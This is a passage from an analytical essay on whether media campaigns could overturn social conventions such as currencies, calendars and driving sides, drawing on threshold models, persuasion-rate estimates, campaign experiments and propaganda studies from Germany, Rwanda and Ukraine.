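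When players set the penalty, they kept it high enough to leave themselves stuck with the old convention. The three economists explain why on VoxEU, an economics site. Players who still preferred blue first chose high penalties for deviators. Those who had come to prefer green then raised theirs too, because each attempt at change made mismatches more common and they wanted the attempts to stop. Faster feedback mostly discouraged the first players to switch, who could see at once that nobody was following.

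At the same threshold, most groups left the convention once members learned what the others wanted. With the poll or the public information, nine of twelve groups left blue, compared with none of six in the baseline (the VoxEU column gives ten of twelve). The payoffs had not changed, only what people thought others would do. Of the treatments in these experiments, these come closest to deliberately shifting expectations. But they had advantages that a hostile campaign lacks, since the information was true, it came from the people running the session, and nearly everyone gained from acting on it.

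In *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (2015), Gërxhani and Bruggeman had 195 participants in Amsterdam choose in groups of five between a norm that paid 100 points and one that paid 120 if enough of the group chose it. Groups were less likely to change when the better norm's arrival was uncertain or its payment was delayed by a week. Talking beforehand helped them choose the better norm, but not reliably when they doubted that the change would come.

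### Calendars, weeks and the side of the road

Governments have tried to replace conventions with far more than information. The outcomes show which replacements last once the government stops pressing.

The French revolutionary government introduced a new calendar in October 1793, with new months and ten-day weeks. The day of rest came every tenth day instead of every seventh. In 1798 the Directory, then the government, ordered shops to close on the tenth day, allowed weddings only on that day, and put on festivals with patriotic songs and banquets. Churchgoers kept Sunday anyway, and merchants still needed the old dates to deal with foreigners. In 1800 the next government required only officials to observe the tenth day, and in 1802 it gave them Sunday back. Napoleon abolished the calendar from 1 January 1806. It had been used in official documents for twelve years, but people had never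 stopped using the seven-day week. The Paris Commune, a revolutionary city government, revived the calendar in May 1871, but the revival ended when the Commune fell a few weeks later.

The Soviet government attacked the same convention in 1929. To keep machines running every day, and to weaken Sunday, it put factories and offices on a five-day cycle and divided the workers into five groups, each with its own day off. Workers now rested more often, one day in five, but complained that their husbands, wives and friends had different days off. Even if everybody obeyed, a worker could expect only one friend in five to be free when she was. In the terms of the formula, *b* was well below *a* however many people switched. Machines also deteriorated, because no one worker was responsible for them. The government replaced the staggered days off in December 1931 with a six-day week in which everyone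 rested together. In June 1940 it restored the seven-day week, which many peasants had never given up.

Sweden's change of driving side in 1967 has held for 59 years. The state spent four years preparing and kept most private cars off the roads that night. The few drivers who were out stopped at ten to five, moved to the right and waited until the hour. Everyone expected everyone else to be on the right from five o'clock, so *p* rose from zero to nearly 100 per cent at once and never came near the threshold for returning. No village kept driving on the left. Accidents fell for some weeks while people drove carefully, then returned to their usual level, but drivers stayed on the right.

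Driving differs from the calendars partly because two calendars can be used side by side, while drivers on one road must all follow the same rule. Morris showed that on many networks two conventions can persist together over a wide range of payoffs, and a churchgoing village could keep its Sundays while the town hall used a ten-day week. Where the old convention survives in such places, people still know how to follow it and have others to follow it with when the pressure ends.

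### A change that succeeds is as hard to undo

Hysteresis makes any convention already in place hard to replace, even one imposed recently. After the American military took Okinawa in 1945, traffic there drove on the right. Japan, where traffic drove on the left, recovered the islands in May 1972, but Okinawans kept driving on the right for another six years. The authorities switched everyone overnight on 30 July 1978, in an operation much like Sweden's. They had to bring in new buses, because the doors of the old ones opened on the wrong side.

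A campaign only needs people to believe it until enough others have acted. After that, learning the truth about how the change began gives nobody a reason to go back. If 70 per cent of the shops already refuse the old notes, an accurate correction will not bring the notes back into use.

People can keep using a currency even when everyone knows that its issuer no longer backs it. In 1993 the Iraqi government withdrew its old 25-dinar notes and gave people a short time to exchange them. The Kurdish north, which Baghdad no longer controlled, went on using the old notes for ten years. No bank backed them and nobody printed more, but every trader expected the next one to take them. After the 2003 invasion the occupying authorities exchanged each note for 150 times its face value in new dinars, and hopes of such an exchange may have accounted for part of the notes' earlier value. Those hopes are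 less of a complication in Somalia, where the central bank stopped working when the government fell in 1991. Everyone knew the bank was gone, but Somalis kept using its shillings for small purchases, even after businessmen imported so many forged notes that the shillings' value fell to little more than the cost of printing them.

The same persistence works against a government that wants people to return to its own currency. Bolivia ended a hyperinflation in 1985, but Bolivians still kept most of their bank deposits in dollars in the early 2000s.

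### Taking a dip for a collapse

A sudden change in behaviour does not always end a convention, though observers tend to announce that it has. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, from 2022, lists the sudden inappropriateness of handshakes after the outbreak of Covid-19 among its examples of norm change. In most places people have since gone back to shaking hands. By the formula, the handshake might not have returned, since nearly everyone had stopped. But people had stopped only until the pandemic ended, and each expected the others to resume then. The share of users measured during an emergency does not show what people expect to happen afterwards. The same caution applies to a run on a shop's stock of foreign coins or a week of empty churches.

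The opposite mistake is to treat obedience as a new convention. An observer in Paris in 1799 who counted dates on official letters would have thought that the republican calendar had taken hold. A better test is what people do where the penalty does not apply, and whether they have discarded what they would need to go back, such as the old notes, signs or price lists.

A long period of stability is also weak evidence that people are content with a convention. In Andreoni's baseline groups, no more than a fifth of players ever chose green, although nearly all preferred it by the end. Someone who saw only their choices would have thought the blue convention was secure. Yet with a single poll at the same threshold, five in six groups abandoned blue.

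Finally, a convention can outlive the reason for it, so an argument that removes the reason may change nothing. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, gives the example of retirement in the United States. The pension system originally encouraged people to stop work at 65. A change in the law in the early 1960s made the expected benefits about the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, but the number of people retiring at exactly 65 remained unusually high until well into the 1990s.

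## How many people a media campaign can move

The second claim of the optimistic argument is that campaigns move few people. Whether that is too few depends on the thresholds in the last two sections. A committed minority of about 24 per cent can overturn a convention when people remember 12 encounters, and shops abandon the old banknotes at a threshold of 60 per cent when changing costs them something. These thresholds are shares of a population, but most campaign studies report votes, approval ratings or sales, so we have to convert one into the other before comparing them.

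### The persuasion rate

Economists convert them with the persuasion rate, the share of people who receive a message, and did not already agree with it, whom it changes. Suppose that a share *y*₀ of people would do something without the message, that the message reaches a share *e* of everyone, and that it changes a fraction *f* of those it reaches who would not otherwise have acted. The share who act is then

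*y* = *y*₀ + *e* × *f* × (1 − *y*₀),

which rearranges to

*f* = (*y* − *y*₀) / (*e* × (1 − *y*₀)).

If some of the comparison group also received the message, *e* is the difference in reach between the groups.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, used the persuasion rate to compare studies of shoppers, voters, donors and investors. In their example, leaflets raise turnout by only one percentage point, but just 10 per cent of the target group received one and 80 per cent would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 per cent. The table shows some of the rates they calculated from the studies.

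| Message | Outcome | Without | With | Share reached | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstep canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Voted | 44.8% | 47.2% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| One to three cards by post, New Haven, 1998 | Voted | 42.2% | 42.8% | assumed 100% | 1.0% |
| Fox News on local cable, United States, 1996–2000 | Republican vote | 56.0% | 56.4% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Independent channel NTV, Russia, 1999 | Vote for anti-Putin parties | 10.7% | 17.0% | 47% | 7.7% |
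| Predictable newspaper endorsement of Al Gore, 2000 | Support for Gore | 75.0% | 75.5% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Surprising newspaper endorsement of Gore, 2000 | Support for Gore | 52.0% | 55.1% | 100% | 6.5% |
| Ten free weeks of *The Washington Post*, 2005 | Democratic vote, from a survey | 56.0% | 67.2% | 94% | 19.5% |

For Fox News, NTV and *The Washington Post*, the economists adapted the formula to vote shares, so the simple version gives a different result.

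Fox News moved the vote by less than half a percentage point, but it persuaded more than one in ten of the extra viewers it reached who weren't already going to vote its way. The second figure measures how persuasive the channel was, but the first is more relevant for judging whether it could overturn a convention.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the persuasion rate varies with the quality of the message and with what the audience already believes. The estimate also depends on how many people the message is assumed to have reached. *Blameocracy* (2025), which estimates how politicians' blaming of opponents affects donations, gives a persuasion rate of 0.94 per cent if the rhetoric could have reached everyone in the average county, and about 9.45 per cent if it reached a tenth of them. The number of extra donors is the same in both cases, so a rate taken from one study has to be used with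 that study's assumption about reach.

### A worked budget

Suppose a campaign against the old banknotes reaches 40 per cent of adults and raises refusal of the notes among them by 4 percentage points. That is an increase of 1.6 percentage points among all adults. If one third of that increase lasts, about 0.5 per cent of adults, or one in 190, are still refusing the notes some weeks later because of the campaign.

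The 4 points correspond to a persuasion rate of 8 per cent if half the people were already refusing the notes, and 4 per cent if none were.

A committed minority of 24 per cent is about 45 times the share of people this campaign moved. If the new convention is worth twice the old one, a minority of just under 10 per cent would be enough, but that is still nearly 20 times the share the campaign moved. The people it moved are not a committed minority either, because many of them would give up when they found that nobody else refused the notes.

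Under much more favourable assumptions, the campaign would reach every adult, none of whom had refused the notes before, and persuade one in five to refuse them from then on. That 20 per cent would be close to the tipping point if the two conventions were equally good, and well past it if the new one were much better. But to get there, a nationwide campaign would have to be as persuasive as ten free weeks of a newspaper, and its effect could not fade.

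The budget counts only people whom the message itself changes. It omits, for example, a shopkeeper who doubts the message but expects her customers to believe it. How many people think that way depends on whether they know that everyone else has heard the message too, which the section on public signals covers.

### How the idea of minimal effects arose

In the 1920s, many writers thought that the press and propaganda could steer the public. Walter Lippmann wrote in 1922 that citizens were largely at the mercy of whoever supplied their picture of the world. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues tested this by interviewing the same voters repeatedly during each of two presidential campaigns, in Ohio in 1940 and in New York State in 1948. As DellaVigna and Gentzkow recount, most voters ended the campaign more convinced of what they had thought at the start. Very few changed parties,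 and those who did had, if anything, seen less of the campaign than the rest.

Joseph Klapper reviewed this and similar research in 1960 and concluded that mass communication was more likely to reinforce people's opinions than to change them, a finding that became known as minimal effects. According to Druckman's *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (2022), Klapper's book gave researchers less reason to study the subject. *The American Voter*, also published in 1960, had a similar influence because it left communication out of its explanation of how people vote. The field revived slowly, and by the mid-1990s scholars were again studying how mass media and conversation affect opinion.

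Even with more interviews, the early studies could not have separated a campaign's effects from the loyalties people already had. People who follow a campaign closely tend to be the most committed partisans, so a link between heavy exposure and loyalty does not show that the campaign had no effect on them. Two rival campaigns could also have moved many people in opposite directions and left the totals unchanged. By the 2010s several reviewers had rejected the view that campaigns have minimal effects, but much of their evidence had a similar problem, because it came from studies that compared people who had chosen what to watch.

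Druckman lists recent conclusions that appear to contradict each other: that campaigns persuade people and that they hardly do, that the effects fade quickly and that they last. He thinks each is an accurate report of a good study. The conclusions differ because the studies differ in the speaker, the topic, the competing messages and how long researchers waited to measure the result.

### What happens when campaigns are tested at random

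Researchers can avoid the problems of the early studies by choosing at random who receives a campaign's message. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 such experiments and close equivalents on American campaigns, covering post, phone calls, canvassing, television and online advertising. It added nine new studies, run with an organisation that sent canvassers door to door in 2015 and 2016. The table gives the averages from the existing experiments.

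| Contest and timing | Average effect on the vote, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Party primary | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The 0.13 points in the top row amount to about one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate Kalla and Broockman allow is one in 175. Their own canvassing studies, which measured the effect of face-to-face contact far more precisely than earlier work, also found an average effect of zero. They had less evidence about television and online advertising.

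Early contact tended to work and then wear off. In a Texas race for governor, the campaign let researchers choose at random which media markets would see its advertisements first. The researchers found that television moved voters by 5.4 points immediately, but they could detect no effect later. The exceptions near election day were unusual. They included a candidate who knocked on doors in person and a campaign that first surveyed voters to find those who disagreed with their own party's candidate on an important issue.

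Kalla and Broockman attribute the gap between general elections and ballot measures to party labels. By November most voters know which party they support, and that settles their choice. A ballot measure has no party label, so a leaflet can still give voters information they will use. A currency or a greeting has no party label either, which makes 3.2 points a better starting estimate than zero for a campaign against a convention. It may still be too high, because a shopkeeper who has taken the same notes fifty times a day for years knows much more about them than most voters know about a proposed sales tax.

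Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested whether advertisements have large effects in some contexts even though their average effect is small. In each of 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they recruited a new national sample, showed some people one or two current campaign advertisements and others a car insurance advertisement, and then asked their opinions of the candidates and how they intended to vote. They tested 49 political advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale and vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, and the effect on vote intention was not distinguishable from zero. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for people in and outside closely fought states, and for attack and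 positive advertisements.

They also show how a literature made up of single experiments could mislead. If journals had published only the statistically significant results about opinion of the candidate, readers would have seen three advertisements that backfired and one that worked very well, and might have built theories to explain the difference.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every experiment that left-leaning American campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020. The archive holds 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, with over 500,000 respondents, and it is complete, so it includes the failures. In races below the presidential level, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020. In the 2020 presidential race, the average effect was 0.8 points. The researchers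 measured these effects immediately after people viewed the advertisements and expect much smaller ones in real use.

Advertisements in the archive commonly did 50 per cent better or worse than average, and nobody could reliably predict which would do well. Features that predicted success in 2018 did not do so in 2020. Testing many versions therefore helps a campaign that can afford it, though not enough to change the budget much. In 2018, an advertisement two standard deviations better than average would have moved about 5 percentage points of its viewers, before any of the effect faded.

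Commercial advertisers have done little better. In the 1960s, the brewer Anheuser-Busch raised its advertising in some markets and cut it in others. Sales rose in both groups of markets, and the firm later spent less on advertising.

### How much of the effect lasts

The assumption that a third of the effect lasts is the least certain input to the budget. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an experiment in which one way of framing a bill raised support for it by 0.71 on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the gain was 0.41, but about half of the participants had dropped out by then, so this figure was not clearly different from 0.71 or from zero.

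In July 2021, political scientists randomly assigned 3,367 Americans to watch a Fox News clip against breaking up the big technology companies, an MSNBC clip in favour, or a cooking video. Immediately afterwards, 64 per cent of the Fox group wanted to break up at least one company, compared with 77 per cent of the cooking group. Only about half of the viewers returned for a second survey a week later, when the figures were 75 and 77 per cent. The MSNBC clip raised the average number of companies that people wanted to break up by 0.49 at first and by 0.23 after a week.

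An earlier experiment by the same researchers, in 2017, had 7,385 people in its first round. The effect of a Fox article against legalising marijuana showed no sign of fading after two weeks. Depending on the message, then, anywhere from a sixth of an effect to all of it can remain after a week or two. A third is a middling guess, so anyone judging a case should also calculate the budget with a sixth and with the full effect.

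### Propaganda with little competition

American campaigns face rivals, a free press and voters who have already heard the arguments. The best evidence from other countries comes from natural experiments, in which geography or engineering happened to determine who could hear a broadcast.

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) calculated the strength of the radio signal in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters. They could compare the same places over time because the broadcasts' content changed twice. German radio was largely apolitical until 1929, when the government introduced news slanted in its own favour and kept the Nazis off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations.

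In the election of September 1930, the Nazis gained less ground where people could receive radio. The researchers estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote instead of 18.2. By the election of March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, radio was helping the party. The researchers estimate that without it the party would have won 41.0 per cent instead of 43.9. That difference of 2.9 points is about a quarter of what the party gained between the elections of November 1932 and March 1933.

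In those five weeks the Nazis also arrested communist leaders, attacked their opponents' meetings and suspended most civil liberties, in places with and without a radio signal. Comparing localities removes whatever affected all of them equally, but it cannot show how well the broadcasts would have worked without the terror. Goebbels, the propaganda minister, boasted that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Some historians have largely accepted this, while others think his boasts led those historians to overestimate propaganda.

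After 1933, in places with a history of antisemitism, the broadcasts increased denunciations and deportations of Jews and open antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. Adena and colleagues identified these places partly by pogroms during the Black Death of 1348–50. In other places, the broadcasts reduced deportations and letters. The economists argue that broadcasts that only told people nobody would punish them for antisemitic acts could not have reduced such acts, so at least part of the effect must have come from changing minds, in one direction or the other. The German estimates therefore mostly do not measure an engineered shift in expectations.

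The Rwandan case is the most extreme. In 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which members of their movement had founded the year before, called on Hutus to take part. Rwanda's hills block radio signals in a nearly random pattern, so Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared the number of people later prosecuted for violence in villages with good and poor reception. He attributes the participation of about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the total, to the station. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

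The militias account for an unusually large part of this. About 77,000 people were prosecuted for organised violence, and the estimates attribute roughly 22,000 of them to RTLM. About 6,000 of these were in villages that the broadcasts affected directly. The other 16,000 joined because neighbouring villages had reception, which fits interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders recruiting people face to face. A message that persuades a few organisers can therefore have a total effect nearly four times its direct effect. A persuasion rate calculated only from listeners leaves out this spillover. The direct effects seem to have been greatest in villages where people had little schooling and Tutsis were a small minority.

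Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, gives radio a narrower role. He argues that it set off a limited number of attacks, spurred on some key people and helped elites to coordinate. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a post on the political science site Good Authority, points out that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate cannot refute Straus's main argument that the broadcasts mattered only amid a wider campaign of violence. Every village in the comparison was in a country where the government had already turned on the Tutsis. A later critic argued that a reception map is a poor guide to who was listening, and found that adding reception to the model did not help it predict violence in places outside the data used to fit it. This weakens confidence in the 10 per cent figure, though a modest real effect could also fail such a test when so much else varies between villages.

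Viewers in Ukraine had a choice of channels. The political scientists Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas studied the country's 2014 elections, when the authorities had ordered cable operators to drop Russian television but viewers near the border could still receive it over the air. They compared neighbouring areas with and without the signal and found that reception substantially raised support for pro-Russian parties and candidates, more by changing votes than by changing turnout. The effect was largest among people who already leaned towards Russia. Among strongly pro-Western voters it was weaker and, to some extent, reversed. Petro Poroshenko, who favoured closer ties with the European Union, still won the presidency in the first round. The comparison is sound only if reception depended on terrain and transmitters and not on old ties across the border, which is harder to establish in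 a border region than in the hills of Rwanda.

None of these broadcasts converted close to a quarter of a population. In Germany and Ukraine, they had the most effect where listeners already leaned their way, and people who leaned the other way became harder to persuade. The success of a campaign against a convention therefore depends partly on how many people would already prefer to leave it. A broadcaster has a far better chance against a regime that most citizens privately detest than against a currency that most people are content to use.

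### Close contests, repetition and long campaigns

An average effect near zero can mislead, because some contests are decided by a few thousand votes, people see the same message many times, and some campaigns last for years. Kalla and Broockman can rule out one version of this objection, that rival campaigns cancel each other out, because the experiments assigned individuals at random. An opponent who did not know the assignment could not have directed a response only at the people the campaign had contacted.

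A better objection is that small effects can matter in close contests. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, a campaign could easily decide a close election by choosing a better-than-average advertisement and showing it to millions of people. In Germany in 1930, another 4.1 percentage points would have put the Nazis within about two points of the Social Democrats, the largest party, and might have strengthened the Nazis' claim on the chancellorship. Small effects matter in these cases because an election has a cut-off and the contest is already near it.

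A small campaign can also be enough if a convention is already near its tipping point. If people remember 12 encounters, the tipping point is 24.2 per cent of the population. The old name survives if 24.0 per cent are committed to using a new name whatever others do, but is replaced if another 0.5 per cent join them. A campaign's budget should therefore depend on how many more committed people it needs to reach the tipping point. For a currency that nearly everyone accepts, that is almost the full percentage, but after a year of high inflation it may be much less.

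The effect of repetition is harder to judge. In the 2017 experiment on marijuana, the researchers gave some people a second article from the same channel a week after the first. They found no reliable sign that two articles did more than one, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an added effect. They calculated that a proper test would need at least 12,000 people, or more than 36,000 with their original design.

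Suppose the banknote campaign repeated its result every month, converting another 0.53 per cent of adults each time. If nobody lapsed, it would reach 25 per cent in just under four years. If a tenth of all its converts lapsed each month, the total would level off at 5.3 per cent, because 0.53 per cent of adults would then be lapsing each month, as many as were joining. The outcome of a long campaign depends more on the lapse rate than on the monthly gain, and experiments that follow people for only a week or two cannot measure that rate. It depends partly on how hard it is to change back, as discussed in the last section, so people who have thrown away their old price lists lapse slowly.

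The Fox News estimate is a useful check because some towns had had the channel for up to four years by the 2000 election. The channel shifted the vote by 0.4 points across viewers and non-viewers combined. It had won over a fair share of its new audience, but that audience was still small after four years.

### Misreading the numbers

The most common mistake is to treat a change in the average score on a scale as the share of people persuaded. The average increase of 0.05 points that Coppock and colleagues found on a five-point scale could mean that one person in 20 moved up one point, or that one in 80 moved from the bottom to the top. It could also mean that everyone moved up by too little to affect what they did.

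The error is worse with expectations. Suppose a survey asks shopkeepers what percentage of their customers will refuse the old notes next month, and a campaign raises the average answer from 5 to 9. That increase doesn't show how many shopkeepers would change what they do. Suppose each would switch only if she expected more than 50 per cent of her customers to refuse. If every answer were close to the average, none would switch. If most shopkeepers still answered 0 and a few had jumped to 80, those few would switch. The average can be the same in both cases, so an analyst should ask for the share of shopkeepers whose answers crossed the threshold.

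People also often mistake a message's effect in a survey for its effect in daily life, where fewer people see it. In Coppock's experiments, between 92 and 95 per cent of people who were shown a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one, because the video was part of a survey they had agreed to take. In an online trial with more than a million and a half Yahoo users, the advertiser's messages reached only 64 per cent of their intended audience, and the 3 per cent rise in purchases could have been due to chance. If a video has an effect of 2.3 points among people who watch it to the end, but only 40 per cent of voters do so and a third of the change lasts, the effect among all voters is about 0.3 points.

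Turnout figures are also a poor guide to whether a campaign can change beliefs or loyalties. The doorstep visits in New Haven had a persuasion rate of 15.6 per cent, but the canvassers were asking people to do something that most of them already approved of. When canvassers in 2016 asked people to vote for a different candidate, the average effect was zero. Refusing a banknote that everyone else accepts is a greater sacrifice than voting, so a high persuasion rate in a turnout campaign is weak evidence that a campaign could get people to do it.

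## How people judge the claims they are told

Most people who saw the advertisements in the last section kept their opinions. One explanation is the third claim of the optimistic argument, that people check what they hear. If their checks are good, they should also work against better or more numerous messages than past campaigns could produce. The quality of the checks depends on what people can compare a message with. When a message is about what other people will do, some conventions give people far more evidence to check it against than others.

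### Why listeners have to check

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that speakers and listeners have different interests. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce an effect in the listener, and sometimes a falsehood does that better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening did more harm than good, and people would stop listening. Since people still rely on one another's word for nearly everything, they must be filtering messages well enough to benefit from listening on average.

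Mercier, who was one of the group, gives a biological example in his 80,000 Hours interview. A foetus benefits from taking more food than it is in the mother's interest to give, and it has no honest way to signal what it needs. The foetus and the mother both produce large amounts of hormones, the foetus to get more food and the mother to resist, and the supply ends up about where it would have been without them. Some gazelles, by contrast, jump on the spot in front of wild dogs. A lame gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can rely on the display and avoid a wasted chase.

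The argument doesn't establish how good the checks are. Listeners only have to gain on average, so they could do badly with a rare kind of message, such as one that reaches a whole country at once, and still be better off listening.

### The checks and the experiments behind them

Understanding a sentence brings to mind some of what listeners already know, so they tend to notice contradictions without searching for them. At 16 months, infants notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing. When several adults working for the experimenters kept giving plainly false answers, most three-year-olds trusted what they saw, though Sperber and colleagues also cite an older study that points the other way. Adults are cautious too. When they estimate the length of the Nile and then see another person's estimate, they move about a third of the way towards it on average.

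The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had reached the opposite conclusion, that people believe first and check afterwards. His participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. If something distracted them during a "false" signal, they tended to remember the statement as true. But it makes no difference to anyone that a Monishna is not a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the design in 2005 with statements where being false would make a difference, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

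People also check whether a source is competent and well-meaning. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before, who have behaved kindly, or whom others describe as kind. Four-year-olds expect a dishonest informant to tell them something false. Adults judge trustworthiness almost at once, though their judgements may be poor. In one experiment, trustworthiness ratings of a face seen for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Even trained people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, including the lies of three-year-olds. To check a source well, the listener has to know its record and its interests.

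Third, people check the argument itself. Mercier and others give people short logical problems with a tempting wrong answer. Most people get them wrong and feel sure they are right, but readily change their minds when someone shows them the correct reasoning. Anyone can verify the answers to these problems on paper, which isn't possible for a claim about what the shops will do on Monday.

### What Mercier makes of mass persuasion

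Viewers have little reason to trust an advertisement, because they know who paid for it and suspect a motive, and it offers no extended argument. They are left with the plausibility check, so they accept what fits their views and ignore the rest. Mercier (2021), in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, concludes that people are "largely immune to mass persuasion", though the German and Rwandan broadcasts in the last section suggest that this immunity is not complete.

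Mercier has explanations for most of the obvious counterexamples. He argues that demagogues mostly sense what a crowd already wants to hear. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, but Galen's authority cannot be the whole reason, because about a third of the world's cultures practised bloodletting and most had never heard of him. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, about 60 per cent of participants are usually said to have given what were presented as the strongest electric shocks, but only about a quarter of those who had no doubt that the shocks were real did so. Mercier admits that he has no good explanation for the popularity of homeopathy in France.

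Explaining rumours and flat-earth belief also requires distinguishing intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. People form intuitive beliefs by perception or simple testimony, and they act on them. If Mercier's wife tells him she will be at home tonight, he plans his evening accordingly. People may hold reflective beliefs just as confidently, but these beliefs have little effect on what they do. Of the millions of people who spread the rumour that Democratic politicians were running a child sex ring from a Washington pizzeria, one went there with a rifle. People who really suspect their own security services of murder keep quiet, as Mercier says Pakistanis do, while those who say the CIA carried out the 9/11 attacks hold conferences about it. Flat-earthers get company and a sense of knowing something others don't. Saying something outrageous can also prove loyalty to a group, because it cuts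 the speaker off from everyone else. Mercier gives a similar explanation for North Korean flatterers' claims that Kim Jong Il could teleport.

This distinction can become circular. The man with the rifle had heard the same rumour as everyone else, and if we call his belief intuitive only because he acted on it, the distinction explains nothing. It is more useful for predicting whether someone will act on a belief, based on how they came by it and whether there is anything obvious to do about it.

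That prediction is not reassuring about conventions. "The shops will refuse this note from Monday" is much more like "I'm at home tonight" than like "the earth is flat", because a shopkeeper who believes it knows exactly what to do. Any protection has to come from her checking the claim, which she should at least do more carefully because her own money is at stake.

### Claims about what other people will do

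The result about the Nile allows a rough calculation. Suppose the shopkeeper expects 2 per cent of the people she deals with to refuse the old notes, and then hears that 90 per cent will. If she moves a third of the way towards that figure, she now expects about 31 per cent to refuse. This is below the 50 per cent at which refusing becomes the better choice when the old and new money are equally good. If she then hears the same claim from what looks like a separate source and moves a third of the remaining distance, she expects about 51 per cent and refuses the old notes.

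A third is probably too much for a rumour from a stranger, since nobody has a motive to lie about the Nile, and people may give a second report less weight than the first. But it clearly matters whether she notices that both reports came from the same source.

It also matters what she can see for herself.

| Convention | What a person can see | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Every oncoming car | Almost nothing |
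| Greetings, dress, everyday words | What the people she meets do | What people do elsewhere, which matters little to her |
| Accepting a banknote | Whether shops took it today | Whether suppliers and banks will take it next month |
| Leaving money in a bank | A queue at her branch | Online withdrawals and other depositors' nerves |
| Obeying a government | Who obeys in public | Who would stop if others did |

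A driver who hears a false report that everyone has switched sides of the road can see that it is wrong from the first oncoming car. False claims about greetings and dress are nearly as easy to check. Watching other people doesn't show whether they support a government, because contented and frightened citizens behave alike in public. People can be badly wrong about what the majority privately wants, as the section on public signals discusses. Claims about money are partly checkable, because people can see others making payments today, but a note is worth taking only if someone will accept it later.

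Even where people can see how others behave, they can't check a claim about what will happen on Monday until Monday comes. A shopkeeper who half believes the rumour may get rid of her notes on Saturday. If enough others do the same, anyone who looks around that day will see people getting rid of their notes and take it as evidence for the rumour.

Checking the source works fairly well against anonymous claims of this kind. Mercier points out that we consider how a speaker would know something, so we believe a friend's news about someone she saw last week. A stranger online knows no more about the plans of a town's shopkeepers than any one of those shopkeepers does. The traders' association does know their plans, so one convincing letter forged in its name is probably more dangerous than a thousand anonymous posts.

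### Repetition

People rate a statement as truer when they have come across it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Roughly, a typical repeated statement gets a higher truth rating than 64 per cent of new ones, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. For news headlines the effect was 0.17 standard deviations, or about 57 per cent.

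Repeating a claim seems to make people believe it more even when they know the subject. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite earlier work in which repetition raised belief in statements that contradicted what participants already knew, and the effect lasted at least a month. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that people who accept climate science are susceptible too.

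Most of these statements were trivia, like the Hopi words, and people may be more vigilant about claims that affect them. A shopkeeper who hears a rumour about the money in her till is likely to ask at once whether it is true. The effect of repetition fell to 0.10, and may have been zero, when people had to judge whether each statement was true the first time they saw it. When people first saw a statement marked as false, repetition on average made it seem less true. These results only partly support the case for vigilance, because Ye and colleagues note that the benefit of judging early seems to wear off after about two days, and that the effect persists when researchers pay people to be accurate. General warnings that some statements might be false made no measurable difference.

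Repetition makes a claim slightly more believable. It should make little difference to whether people think the shop next door accepts the notes, since they can go and check. It could matter more for a claim that most citizens secretly hate the government, because nothing they see in the street contradicts it.

### Trust in the wrong source

*Book Review*, a critical post about Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are not gullible but denies that this makes deception rare. Some of its evidence comes from Mercier. Around 1850, Samuel Thompson, the first person to be called a con man, approached strangers in New York and Philadelphia as if he knew them and asked whether they trusted him with their watches, and some handed them over. Mercier once gave twenty euros to a man who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet. Mercier thinks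 the victims were more embarrassed than convinced, because it is awkward to call a respectable person a fraud to his face. The reviewer replies that every society has people ready to use that awkwardness.

I think the reviewer has the stronger argument, though it applies more to face-to-face fraud than to campaigns, because a poster cannot embarrass anyone. But a campaign can use the name of someone people have learned to trust.

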